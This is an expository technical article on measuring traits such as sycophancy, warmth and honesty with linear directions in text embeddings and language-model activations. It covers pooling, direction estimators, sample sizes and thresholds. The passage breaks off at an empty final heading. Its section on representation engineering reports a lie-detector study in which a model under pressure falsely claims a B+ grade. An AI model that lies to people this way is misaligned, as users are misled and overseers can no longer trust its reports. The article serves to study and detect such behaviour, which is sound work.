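# Reading behavioural traits from text embeddings with linear trait directions

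## Text embeddings, activations and directions

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network, called an embedding model or embedder, computes from a sentence or document. Programs compare embeddings to find documents that answer a query or to group similar documents. Embeddings can also be used to measure a trait such as flattery, distress or cheerfulness. If embeddings shift in a consistent direction as texts show more of that trait, a program can use the direction to score a new document's embedding with a few thousand multiplications and additions.

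Representation engineering applies the same idea inside language models. Researchers look for directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and sometimes shift the activations along those directions to change what the model writes. Both methods assume that networks store concepts in a roughly linear way, and they share the same possible weaknesses. The direction may track a text's subject matter instead of the trait, a straight line may fit the trait badly, and a text's score may reveal little about its writer.

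### From a document to one vector

An embedder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to a point in a space with one dimension per number. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, so the vector for "cold" differs between a remark about the weather and one about someone's manner. A document of 300 tokens leaves the last layer as 300 vectors, which pooling reduces to one.

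Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, write pooling as a weighted sum:

x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the vector of the i-th token and αᵢ is its weight. Mean pooling sets every weight to 1/n. Last-token pooling sets the final weight to 1 and all the others to 0. The better choice depends on how attention works in the model. In older encoder models such as BERT, each token's vector depends on the whole text, so the mean is a balanced summary, though some embedders use the first token's vector instead. In decoder-only models, the design behind most chatbots, each vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last vector can reflect the full text, and last-token pooling is the usual choice.

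*Learning to Compress* (2025) describes a weakness of last-token pooling. A language model's training shapes the last token's vector to predict the next token, and a vector that is good for prediction may not summarise the text well. One remedy is a prompt that asks for the meaning of the text in one word. With such a prompt, last-token pooling beat both mean and weighted-mean pooling in the tests of *ReverseEOL* (2026). These choices are largely empirical. For example, appending a special end-of-text token and using its vector worked well in earlier research, but did worse than using the ordinary last token in the clustering tests of *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025).

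Many embedders finish by normalising the vector, which means scaling it to length one. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). After this step, every embedding lies on a sphere of radius one, so embeddings can differ only in direction.

### Why subject matter usually dominates

Developers seldom use a pretrained language model as an embedder without further training. The standard method is contrastive training on pairs of texts that belong together. For a text x with a matching text y⁺ and a set of non-matching texts yᵢ⁻, the usual loss is

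L = −log [ exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(x, yᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ]

where s is a similarity between two embeddings, normally their cosine or dot product, and τ is a constant that controls how heavily the most similar non-matches count. The loss falls when matching texts move together and non-matching texts move apart.

What counts as similar therefore depends on the training pairs. The large web collections listed by Zhang and colleagues pair page titles with body text, paper titles with abstracts, forum questions with answers, and posts with comments. The two texts in a pair share a subject but often little else. A furious question about a broken boiler and a patient reply to it count as a match, so training rewards an embedder for placing them close together despite their different tones. In a space built this way, subject matter should account for most of the variation and tone for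 much less.

Developers can also turn classification datasets into pairs by matching texts with the same label. Zhang and colleagues' inventory includes datasets of emotions, toxic comments, and positive and negative reviews, and training on these directly rewards an embedder for separating joy from anger. The inventory has no comparable dataset for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, so any trace of it in the embedding has to come from pretraining or from its overlap with other properties.

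### Activations inside a language model

An activation is the vector that a language model holds at one layer and one token while it processes text. A model with 28 layers produces 8,400 of them for a 300-token document, where an embedder returns a single vector. (An embedder has activations of its own, but its users normally receive only the pooled output.)

The extra vectors give an investigator choices that the user of an embedder does not have, such as which layer to use. The studies reviewed in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) mostly find linear structure clearest in the middle layers. One of them covered hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, and in a 28-layer model both reading and altering these worked best at the 15th layer. Embedders usually pool the last layer. It is not yet known why the middle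 layers do better, since the theory that predicts linear structure applies to the final layer. Changing an activation can also change the model's next words, because later layers compute with it, whereas no later layers process a finished embedding.

Recording the activations behind a text requires access to the internals of the model that wrote it, but an embedder accepts any text, including text written by a person or a closed model.

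### Dot product, projection and cosine

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. In a two-dimensional example, the trait direction is the arrow v = (0.6, 0.8), which points up and to the right and has length one. A text at x = (5, 0), directly to the right of the origin, has a dot product with v of 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. A perpendicular from the tip of x to the line through v meets that line 3 units from the origin, and this distance is the projection of x onto v. A text at (4, −3) has a dot product of 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 because its arrow is at a right angle to v, so it has no component along the trait direction, however far it lies from the origin.

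In general, x · v = |x| |v| cos θ, where the bars denote length and θ is the angle between x and v. When v has length one, the dot product equals the projection, |x| cos θ. When x also has length one, the dot product, the projection and the cosine are all equal. Scaling the text at (5, 0) down to (1, 0) lowers its projection from 3 to 0.6 and leaves its cosine at 0.6.

The trait score is this dot product, so under mean pooling a text's score is the average of its tokens' scores. One effusive sentence in a report of twenty sentences of equal length counts for about a twentieth of that average, unless attention has spread its tone into the vectors of other sentences.

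Normalising embeddings to unit length changes the spacing of trait scores and can change their order. Suppose a text's embedding has a component of length z along the trait direction and a remainder of length r at right angles to it. Its score after normalisation is z/√(z² + r²). With r fixed at 1, the values z = 1, 2 and 3 give scores of 0.71, 0.89 and 0.95, so the order is preserved but equal steps in z no longer give equal steps in score. If r also varies, the order can change. A text with z = 1.5 and r = 2 scores 0.6, while a text with z = 1 and r = 1 scores 0.71 despite its smaller trait component.

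### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode concepts approximately as directions in their vector spaces. In the best-known example, which predates today's language models, the vector from "king" to "queen" in some word embeddings is nearly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman". *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats the hypothesis as the foundation of representation engineering but acknowledges that not all representations are perfectly linear.

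Several claims go under this one name. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish a subspace reading, in which all pairs like king and queen differ along a common line, from a measurement reading and an intervention reading. For trait scores it helps to separate three claims:

- A linear function can read the concept. Some vector w exists such that w · x, perhaps plus a constant, predicts whether or how far the concept is present. A function fitted for this purpose is a linear probe.
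- Adding a vector can change the concept. If one adds a multiple of some vector v to an activation, the model's output shifts in that concept and stays put in others. This is steering.
- Intensity grows along the direction. A text with more of the concept lies further along v, so that the projection works as a scale.

None of these can substitute for another. A linear function may separate two classes perfectly even when no single step leads from members of one class to members of the other, as *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out for image models. Separation does not imply a scale either. A probe could sort flattering from neutral replies without error and still give mild and extreme flattery the same score. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah defines a linear representation by two properties, "Intensity as Scaling" and the combination of features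 by addition. He leaves open whether readability by a linear function should be a third. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) also lists, among the assumptions of the standard hypothesis, that the size of the projection reflects the strength of the concept. Reporting a trait score as a quantity relies on this assumption, which can only be tested with graded examples.

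Reading a concept and changing it can also require different vectors. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) write an activation as a sum of representation vectors, each multiplied by its feature's strength, and use a separate probe vector to recover each strength. They illustrate the difference in two dimensions with the features "cat" and "happy". Let "cat" have the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" the vector (1, 1), which are not at right angles. A text with cat strength 2 and happy strength 3 lies at 2(1, 0) + 3(1, 1) = (5, 3). The probe (0, 1) returns the correct happy strength, 3, because it is at right angles to the cat vector. Using the happy vector (1, 1) as the probe returns 8, of which 2 comes from "cat". Similarly, a trait score computed with a representation vector can partly reflect the text's subject.

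The same framework explains how a vector of a few thousand numbers could represent many traits and topics at once. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k features are active in any one text, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features and read each with a linear probe, up to a small error. Non-linear methods can work with roughly k log(m/k) dimensions. Reading with dot products alone therefore requires more dimensions, and the difference grows with the number of features active in a text.

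Park and colleagues prove that the readings are connected in the final layer of a language model. If the differences between word pairs share a direction, that direction predicts which word of a pair the model will favour. Adding a matching input-side vector to the representation of the context shifts the odds between the two words. Stretching and shearing the final-layer vectors changes the angles between them, and so their cosines, but the model's predictions stay the same if its output weights are adjusted to compensate. Training on next-word prediction therefore does not determine which angles are meaningful. Park and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary dot product with an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that probes and steering vectors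 change by different rules under such transformations, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers.

Ordinary cosines are easier to justify for text embedders, at least at their output. The contrastive loss is computed from cosines or dot products, so arbitrarily stretching the embedding space would change the loss. Training therefore shapes the ordinary geometry of that space, which makes cosines between whole documents meaningful, but the angle between a document and a particular trait direction may not be.

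Lee and colleagues object to the hypothesis as commonly stated. The strong form, that all features are linear, is false because several studies have found features with other shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week, while the weak form, that some features are linear, could not be refuted by any result. They propose stating the hypothesis only for a given model, place in the model, feature and dataset. They use the board game Othello to show how much the choice of feature matters. Probes on a model trained on game records told black from white stones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but told "my" stones from "your" stones with 99 per cent. Their survey's table of positive findings includes sycophancy and sentiment, but all of these findings come from the activations of particular language models. By the survey's standard, they cannot be assumed to hold for the pooled output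 of an embedder without a new test.

### Traits, texts and writers

A behavioural trait here means a graded property of behaviour or expression that can vary while the topic stays the same. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it, while the warm reply first acknowledges the stress and then offers much the same advice. The replies differ mainly in warmth. Two texts that differ in the trait but match in other respects form a contrastive pair.

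The dot product of a trait direction and one document's embedding can at best measure a trait in the text, such as the warmth of the second reply. It can't establish the writer's disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. One person could write both of Lambert's replies within five minutes, a curt person can follow a customer-service script, and a language model can adopt a tone on request. Inferring a disposition requires further evidence, such as many texts by the same writer under varied conditions.

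### Measures of agreement

Researchers check trait scores against human ratings or known labels, and three statistics do most of this work.

- Rank correlation compares the order in which two lists place the same texts, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse.
- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the trait outscores a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.
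- Quadratic-weighted kappa measures agreement on ordered grades beyond what chance would produce, with a penalty that grows as the square of the distance, so that a miss by two grades costs four times as much as a miss by one.

Rank correlation and AUROC depend only on order, so a score with badly uneven spacing can still do well on both. Kappa is calculated from grades, so someone must first choose the cut-offs that turn a continuous score into "none", "some" or "strong".

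## How a trait direction is learned and turned into a score

To score a trait, an investigator defines it and gathers texts that show it and texts that do not. The investigator embeds all the texts, estimates the direction from the non-trait embeddings to the trait embeddings, and scales it to length one. The score for a text not used in the estimate is the dot product of its embedding with this direction. A yes-or-no answer also requires a threshold.

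### Choosing and embedding the texts

A trait's definition has to specify both ends of the scale, because the choice of opposite changes the direction. For example, the opposite of a flattering reply could be a plain one or an insulting one. Plain replies are at the bottom of a scale that runs from plain to flattering, but near the middle of one that runs from insulting to flattering.

Contrastive texts can come from labelled collections, from people who rewrite a text to add or remove the trait, or from a language model. For sycophancy, an investigator can ask a model the same question twice, once with an instruction to please the user and once with an instruction to be accurate even when that means disagreeing. Someone has to check the replies, because models do not always follow instructions. *CG-Probes* (2026), which scores patients' queries on several graded axes, pairs each baseline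 query with a higher-grade variant on the same topic. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) recommends pairs that are extreme opposites on one dimension and alike in the others. Extreme pairs make the direction easier to estimate, but they can't show whether texts that express the trait moderately get intermediate scores.

A trait direction has to be tested on texts that were not used to estimate it. Both members of a pair, and all rewrites of one original, belong in the same split, or the test set will contain near-copies of the training texts. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) computes its difference in means from only the training split and uses a validation split to select its trained classifiers.

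New texts must also go through the same embedder, with the same settings, as the training pairs. A direction learned in one embedder is useless in another because the entries of their vectors do not correspond. *CG-Probes* compares four embedders whose vectors have between 3,072 and 5,376 entries. Some accept an instruction describing what the embedding is for. The method fits a separate direction for every combination of axis, embedder and instruction type, and applies the same instruction to training pairs and new queries.

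### Difference in means

The simplest estimator subtracts the average embedding of the non-trait texts, μ₋, from the average embedding of the trait texts, μ₊, and divides by the length of the result:

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|

*CG-Probes* averages the differences within pairs instead, which gives the same vector because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Pairing therefore changes the result only by making both groups of texts cover the same topics. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) uses the same formula to build a sentiment direction from positive and negative sentences.

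For example, suppose an embedding has three coordinates, the first for the trait and the other two for the topics of cooking and travel. The trait texts have embeddings (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), and their paired non-trait texts have embeddings (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). All four vectors have length one.

- The group means are μ₊ = (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and μ₋ = (0, 0.5, 0.5).
- Their difference is (0.6, −0.1, −0.1), which has length √0.38 ≈ 0.616.
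- Dividing by that length gives v ≈ (0.973, −0.162, −0.162).
- Each trait text scores 0.973 × 0.6 − 0.162 × 0.8 ≈ 0.454, and each non-trait text scores −0.162.

A new cooking text at (0.28, 0.96, 0) scores 0.973 × 0.28 − 0.162 × 0.96 ≈ 0.117. The midpoint between the two groups' scores is 0.146, so this text falls slightly on the non-trait side.

The negative entries in v come from normalisation. Each text's embedding has length one, so adding the trait shrinks the topic coordinate, here from 1 to 0.8. Topic therefore still affects the score slightly, even though the pairs match perfectly. For example, a text with the same trait coordinate of 0.28 but equal cooking and travel coordinates, (0.28, 0.68, 0.68), scores only 0.05.

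### The first principal component of pair differences

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Applied to the pair differences dᵢ = xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻, it selects the unit vector w that maximises

Σᵢ (w · dᵢ)²

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) attributes this approach to a 2023 paper on representation engineering by Andy Zou and colleagues. In the worked example, the pair differences are (0.6, −0.2, 0) and (0.6, 0, −0.2), and their first component is again (0.973, −0.162, −0.162).

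Standard software, however, subtracts the mean from the vectors before finding the component. Here that leaves (0, −0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.1, −0.1), whose first component is (0, 0.707, −0.707). This direction separates cooking from travel and does not measure the trait at all. Reversing the sign of half the differences beforehand solves the problem, because subtracting the mean then no longer removes the trait. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the investigator has to use the labels to decide which end is high.

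Even without centring, the squares in the formula give the first component a weakness that the difference in means does not have. Suppose the two texts in each pair differ a lot in length, with the trait text longer in half the pairs and shorter in the rest. The length differences cancel in the difference in means, but their squares add up, so the first component may follow length instead of the trait.

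### Linear discriminant analysis

The difference in means takes no account of how widely texts within a group vary. Fisher's criterion, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) states it, looks for the direction that maximises the variance between the groups relative to the variance within them. Its solution, linear discriminant analysis or LDA, is

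w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the within-group covariance matrix. The matrix records how much texts in the same group vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same group already differ widely.

If the variance is the same in all directions, then Σ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, and w = (μ₊ − μ₋)/σ². Dividing by a positive constant doesn't change the direction, so LDA reduces to the difference in means.

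When the variance differs between axes, the difference in means and LDA can give very different directions. Suppose trait texts exceed the others by 0.2 on each of two axes, while the variance within each group is 0.01 on the first axis and 0.09 on the second. The difference in means weights both axes equally, giving the unit direction (0.71, 0.71). LDA weights them by 0.2/0.01 = 20 and 0.2/0.09 ≈ 2.2, giving the unit direction (0.99, 0.11). If the scores follow bell curves, AUROC is 0.81 with the difference in means and 0.93 with LDA.

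Centring, which subtracts the average embedding from each text's embedding, can't produce this improvement. It shifts every score on a given direction by the same amount, so the order of the scores and the difference in means stay the same. Centring matters mainly for methods without a constant term and for anyone who rescales the vectors to length one afterwards.

Whitening corrects for unequal variance by multiplying every embedding by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the within-group variance one in every direction. In the two-axis example, it divides the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 0.3, so the difference between the means becomes (2, 0.67). Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that projecting whitened vectors onto the whitened difference in means gives exactly the LDA score.

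Garg and colleagues' "cat" and "happy" example shows the same contrast. If happy and unhappy texts both vary widely in how much they are about cats, the difference in means is close to the representation vector of "happy", (1, 1), while the LDA direction is closer to the probe (0, 1), which is at right angles to "cat".

### Estimating the covariance matrix

The difficulty with LDA is estimating Σ. For embeddings of 4,000 entries, the matrix contains about eight million distinct numbers, and with fewer texts than dimensions it has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to each diagonal entry:

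w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

A very large λ gives the difference in means, and a small λ applies nearly the full correction. Sadeghi and Becker tested the full range of λ on activations from three language models, using true and false answers for one concept and positive and negative reviews for another. Held-out AUROC peaked at 0.96 to 0.98 when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. The directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference in means.

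These gains were measured on activations, and in one of the three models the difference in means had a large component that didn't help read the concept. Contrastive training may spread the variance of text embeddings more evenly across directions, which would make the correction less useful, so each embedder should be tested with and without it.

When there are fewer texts than dimensions, letting λ shrink towards zero gives all training texts in the same group exactly the same score. *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) lists a classifier with this property, called maximal data piling. The same happens in the three-dimensional example, where both trait texts score 0.454 and both non-trait texts score −0.162. With thousands of dimensions and a few dozen texts, some direction will separate the groups this way for almost any labels, including random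 ones, so perfect separation of the training texts is no evidence that the direction represents a trait.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) makes the covariance matrix manageable in another way, by applying LDA only within the 200 directions along which the activations vary most. In a text embedding, subject matter probably accounts for most of the variance, so this step could discard the directions that carry a trait such as flattery.

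### Logistic and ridge regression

Regression learns the direction by predicting labels. With labels yᵢ of +1 for trait texts and −1 for the others, logistic regression minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))) + λ|w|²

and ridge regression minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ − b)² + λ|w|²

Here b is a constant and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Ridge regression also accepts graded labels, such as ratings from 1 to 7 or Big Five personality scores, so it can use texts that show a trait moderately, which a two-group method would have to discard or force into a group.

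With two labels, ridge regression gives the same direction as LDA with a matching λ, and under a very strong penalty both ridge and logistic regression give the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression without a penalty finds the LDA direction if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance and the data are unlimited.

With limited training data and thousands of dimensions, a hyperplane can usually separate the two groups of training texts without error. Logistic regression with little or no penalty then approaches the direction with the widest margin between the groups, which depends only on the texts nearest the boundary. Marks and Tegmark illustrate the problem with a second feature that varies independently of truth but whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from the second feature,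 while the difference in means still recovers the truth direction.

The covariance correction helps when new texts resemble the training texts and may hurt when they do not. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply it only to test statements from the same dataset, and use the plain difference in means for other datasets. The difference in means was, on average across those other datasets, about as accurate as logistic regression in the two larger of their three models and less accurate in the smallest. Sadeghi and Becker found a large advantage for the corrected direction on held-out texts from the same datasets. A regularised LDA or ridge direction is therefore better for scoring more texts of the same kind, if there are enough examples to set λ. With few examples or unfamiliar texts, the difference in means is a reasonable default and has nothing to tune.

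### How many pairs are needed

For the difference in means, a short derivation gives the number. Suppose each text's embedding is the true mean of its group plus independent noise. Let δ be the distance between the true means, v the unit vector from one to the other, and s² the total noise variance of one text, summed over all dimensions. Averaging N texts divides the noise variance by N, and subtracting one average from the other adds the two noise variances together. The estimated difference is therefore

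d = δv + e, where the expected value of |e|² is 2s²/N

In a space with many dimensions, noise that spreads over many of them has almost no component along any particular direction, so e is nearly at right angles to v. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of d is about √(δ² + 2s²/N), and the cosine between the estimated and true directions is

cos θ ≈ δ / √(δ² + 2s²/N)

For δ = 0.2 and s² = 0.3, the cosine is 0.2/√(0.04 + 0.04) ≈ 0.71 with 15 pairs and 0.2/√(0.04 + 0.0044) ≈ 0.95 with 135 pairs. Halving δ quadruples the number of pairs needed for the same cosine.

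| Pairs (s² = 0.3) | Cosine if δ = 0.2 | Cosine if δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 15 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 135 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

For embeddings of length one, s² equals one minus the average cosine between different texts in the same group, so it is easy to estimate. An average cosine of 0.7 gives an s² of 0.3. Matching pairs reduces noise because whatever the two texts share cancels when they are subtracted. If subject matter accounts for two thirds of s² and the pairs match perfectly on it, 5 matched pairs give as little noise as 15 unmatched ones. The formula also assumes that pairs are independent, so 135 rewrites of the same few templates reduce noise much less than 135 independent pairs would.

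Experiments on activations are consistent with this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) drew random subsets from 500 pairs in each of 36 behaviour datasets and compared each subset's difference in means with that of all 500. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These cosines slightly overstate how close each subset's direction is to the true one, because the subset is part of the full set and shares some of its noise. Under the assumptions of the derivation, an observed cosine of 0.90 at 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.87 with the true direction.

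According to the derivation, the raw difference should also get shorter as pairs are added, from 0.28 at 15 pairs to 0.21 at 135 in the running example. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that the difference for a "vegan" persona shrank with more examples while steering improved. When a difference vector from a small sample is long, much of its length may be due to noise.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) divides the squared length of the difference by the summed variances of the two groups. This ratio estimates δ²/2s², which determines how many pairs the formula requires. In the paper's simulations, where the true direction was known, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. Small samples inflate the ratio. With 15 pairs in the running example, it would be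 about 0.13 when the true value is 0.07.

Held-out texts give a more direct check on how close a learned direction is to the true one. The 15-pair direction separates the average scores of its own training texts by 0.28, but those of new texts by only 0.2 × 0.71 ≈ 0.14. The ratio of the held-out gap to the training gap, here one half, is approximately the square of the cosine between the learned and true directions, so an investigator can estimate that cosine without knowing the true direction.

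Learning the direction from fewer pairs lowers ranking accuracy less than it lowers the cosine with the true direction. If the noise in the running example is normally distributed and spreads evenly over 50 dimensions, the AUROC is 0.97 for the true direction, 0.96 for the direction learned from 135 pairs and 0.90 for the one learned from 15.

### When trait texts are scarce

When a trait is rare, an investigator may have five texts that show it and thousands that don't. With n₊ trait texts and n₋ non-trait texts, the noise term 2s²/N becomes s²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). Even an unlimited supply of non-trait texts would remove only the s²/n₋ part, which helps as much as doubling the number of balanced pairs. In the running example, with 5 trait texts, going from 5 to 1,750 non-trait texts raises the cosine from 0.50 to 0.63. With 100 trait texts, going from 100 to 1,750 non-trait texts raises it only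 from 0.93 to 0.96.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found a similar pattern in language-model activations. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers, either with equal numbers of positive and negative examples or with a large surplus of negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). With 1 to 10 positives, the surplus raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. Their probes included several trained designs, so the derivation for the difference in means explains these results only roughly.

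The surplus helped less when Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails. With 1 to 10 positives, it raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall, the share of spam detected, by 0.031 at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. With 50 to 150 positives, it lowered both measures. This may be because a probe trained on a large pool of ordinary emails learns features of emails as well as features of spam.

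They also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write extra spam from the few real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the real examples would have. Averaged over all 13 probe designs, tripling worked best. Expanding the set ten- or twentyfold made performance worse, and much worse for probes that compare a text with each group's average. Generated texts share the quirks of their few sources and of the model that wrote them, so their noise does not average out the way the derivation assumes.

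Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for current models, and they tested only activations. Their results support collecting many ordinary texts when trait texts are scarce, but they do not show that five examples are enough to find flattery in a text embedding.

### From a raw score to a scale

The zero point of a raw trait score is arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every embedding would shift all scores equally without changing how texts compare, and most embedders do not place their average text at the origin. In the worked example, texts with none of the trait score −0.162, so a score of zero would indicate a little of the trait.

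The score has no natural unit. In the activations that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in one model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in another, so typical scores would differ by a factor of several hundred. Normalising embeddings to length one limits scores to the range from −1 to 1, but 0.2 on a flattery direction is still not comparable with 0.2 on a distress direction, because texts with and without the trait may be further apart for one trait than for the other.

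One remedy is to define the scale using the two groups of training texts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* sets the average non-trait text at −1 and the average trait text at +1. The new text in the worked example then scores (0.117 − 0.146)/0.308 ≈ −0.09. If the trait texts were extreme, ordinary flattery will score well below +1. A small training set also exaggerates the distance between the two averages, so new texts score closer to 0.

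A z-score instead subtracts the average score of a reference collection and divides by the standard deviation of the collection's scores. With a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the new text's score of 0.117 becomes a z-score of 0.84, meaning it is 0.84 standard deviations above the average. A z-score measures how unusual a text is relative to the collection and allows several traits to share a chart, but it doesn't measure how much of the trait is present. The same letter could have a high flattery z-score among contracts and a low one among fan mail. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation for each new batch would also hide any change in the average level of the trait.

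### Setting a threshold

A threshold turns the score into a decision. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* both use the midpoint between the two groups' average scores. For the difference in means, this assigns each text to the group with the nearer mean. The midpoint minimises errors if the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the groups are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious.

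Rare traits violate the assumption that texts with and without the trait are equally common. Suppose the average scores of the two groups differ by 0.2, each group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, and 100 of 10,000 texts show the trait. AUROC is then 0.96. A threshold at the midpoint flags 89 of the 100 trait texts and about 1,050 of the others, so only about one flagged text in thirteen has the trait. Raising the threshold until it flags 1 per cent of non-trait texts reduces false alarms to 99 and correct detections to 57. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore report recall at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate alongside AUROC.

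Thresholds should be set on labelled texts that were not used to estimate the direction or test the final result. Ideally, the trait is as common in these texts as it will be in use. Three grades, such as "none", "some" and "strong", need two thresholds, and setting them requires examples labelled with those grades. Changing the embedder, the instruction or the type of document can shift the scores, so the thresholds need rechecking after any such change, even if the ranking of texts still looks right.

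## The case for reading traits inside the model

Supporters of representation engineering hold that a language model's traits correspond to directions in its activations, and that researchers can test a direction by steering the model along it and checking whether the trait becomes stronger in the output. By contrast, a score computed from finished text can only correlate with a trait. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Representation Engineering* that a reading method deserves more trust if its directions can also be used to control the model, because the evidence for it is then causal. They also argue that activations can contain information that the output lacks, since a model may represent an answer as false and give it anyway.

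### The reading procedure of 2023

Zou and colleagues compare their procedure to brain imaging. To read a concept such as truthfulness, they ask the model to consider how truthful each short text is, using a template that ends with the unfinished sentence "The amount of truthfulness is". At the last token the model is about to predict an answer, so the activation there should reflect its estimate. Leaving out the template greatly reduced accuracy in a test on pairs of scenarios, one of which had higher utility (roughly, a more pleasant outcome).

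To read a behaviour such as honesty, the investigator instructs the model to be honest in one run and dishonest in another, and uses the same statement as the reply in both. The investigator records an activation at every token of the reply, because the model has to follow the instruction throughout.

The investigator then pairs the activations, subtracts one from the other in each pair, and takes the first principal component of the differences as the direction. For behaviours, the investigator also reverses the sign of every other difference to avoid the centring problem described earlier. Only a few stimuli need labels, to determine which end of the direction is high and which layer works best. Between 5 and 128 stimuli were usually enough.

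Accurate scores on held-out texts show only a correlation, so Zou and colleagues propose three further tests:

- Manipulation adds or subtracts the direction and looks for a change in behaviour.
- Termination removes an activation's component along the direction, replacing x with x − (x · v)v, and measures how far performance drops. A large drop suggests that the model needs the direction for the task.
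- Recovery removes the concept completely and then restores only the direction. If performance returns, the direction is sufficient.

### Honesty, truthfulness and utility

The honesty direction distinguished instructed honesty from instructed dishonesty in held-out examples with over 90 per cent accuracy. Zou and colleagues built a lie detector from it by summing each token's dishonesty scores over 20 middle layers. In one scenario, a student has thrown out the teacher's gradebook and must report a D−. Under added pressure, the model claimed a B+, and the dishonesty scores rose. They also rose in the honest version, at the words "say that I did better", where the model was explaining why it would not lie. Zou and colleagues interpret this as neural activity associated with lying, but the direction may instead have responded to the topic of lying.

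Zou and colleagues' main evidence that activations contain more than the output comes from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test whose questions invite common misconceptions. Averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, choosing the most probable answer was right 32 per cent of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest truthfulness score was right 57 to 61 per cent of the time, depending on which of three sets of stimuli was used to find the direction. More than half of this improvement did not require access to activations, though, because accuracy rose to 47 per cent when the models rated each answer's truthfulness in words.

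Steering had a smaller effect on the same test. Steering with a fixed honesty direction, learned from unrelated instructions, raised accuracy from 31.0 to 34.1 per cent in the smallest model and from 35.9 to 42.4 per cent in the middle one. Steering with a new vector for each input, computed as the difference between the model's activations under a truthful and an untruthful instruction, raised accuracy to 47.9 and 54.0 per cent respectively, but took more than three times the computation.

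Zou and colleagues compared several ways of estimating a direction for utility. To test manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. They then used a sentiment classifier to check which continuation was more positive. The direction from logistic regression classified scenarios most accurately but barely changed the continuations. The difference in means performed best over reading, manipulation and termination together.

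### From a description to a persona vector

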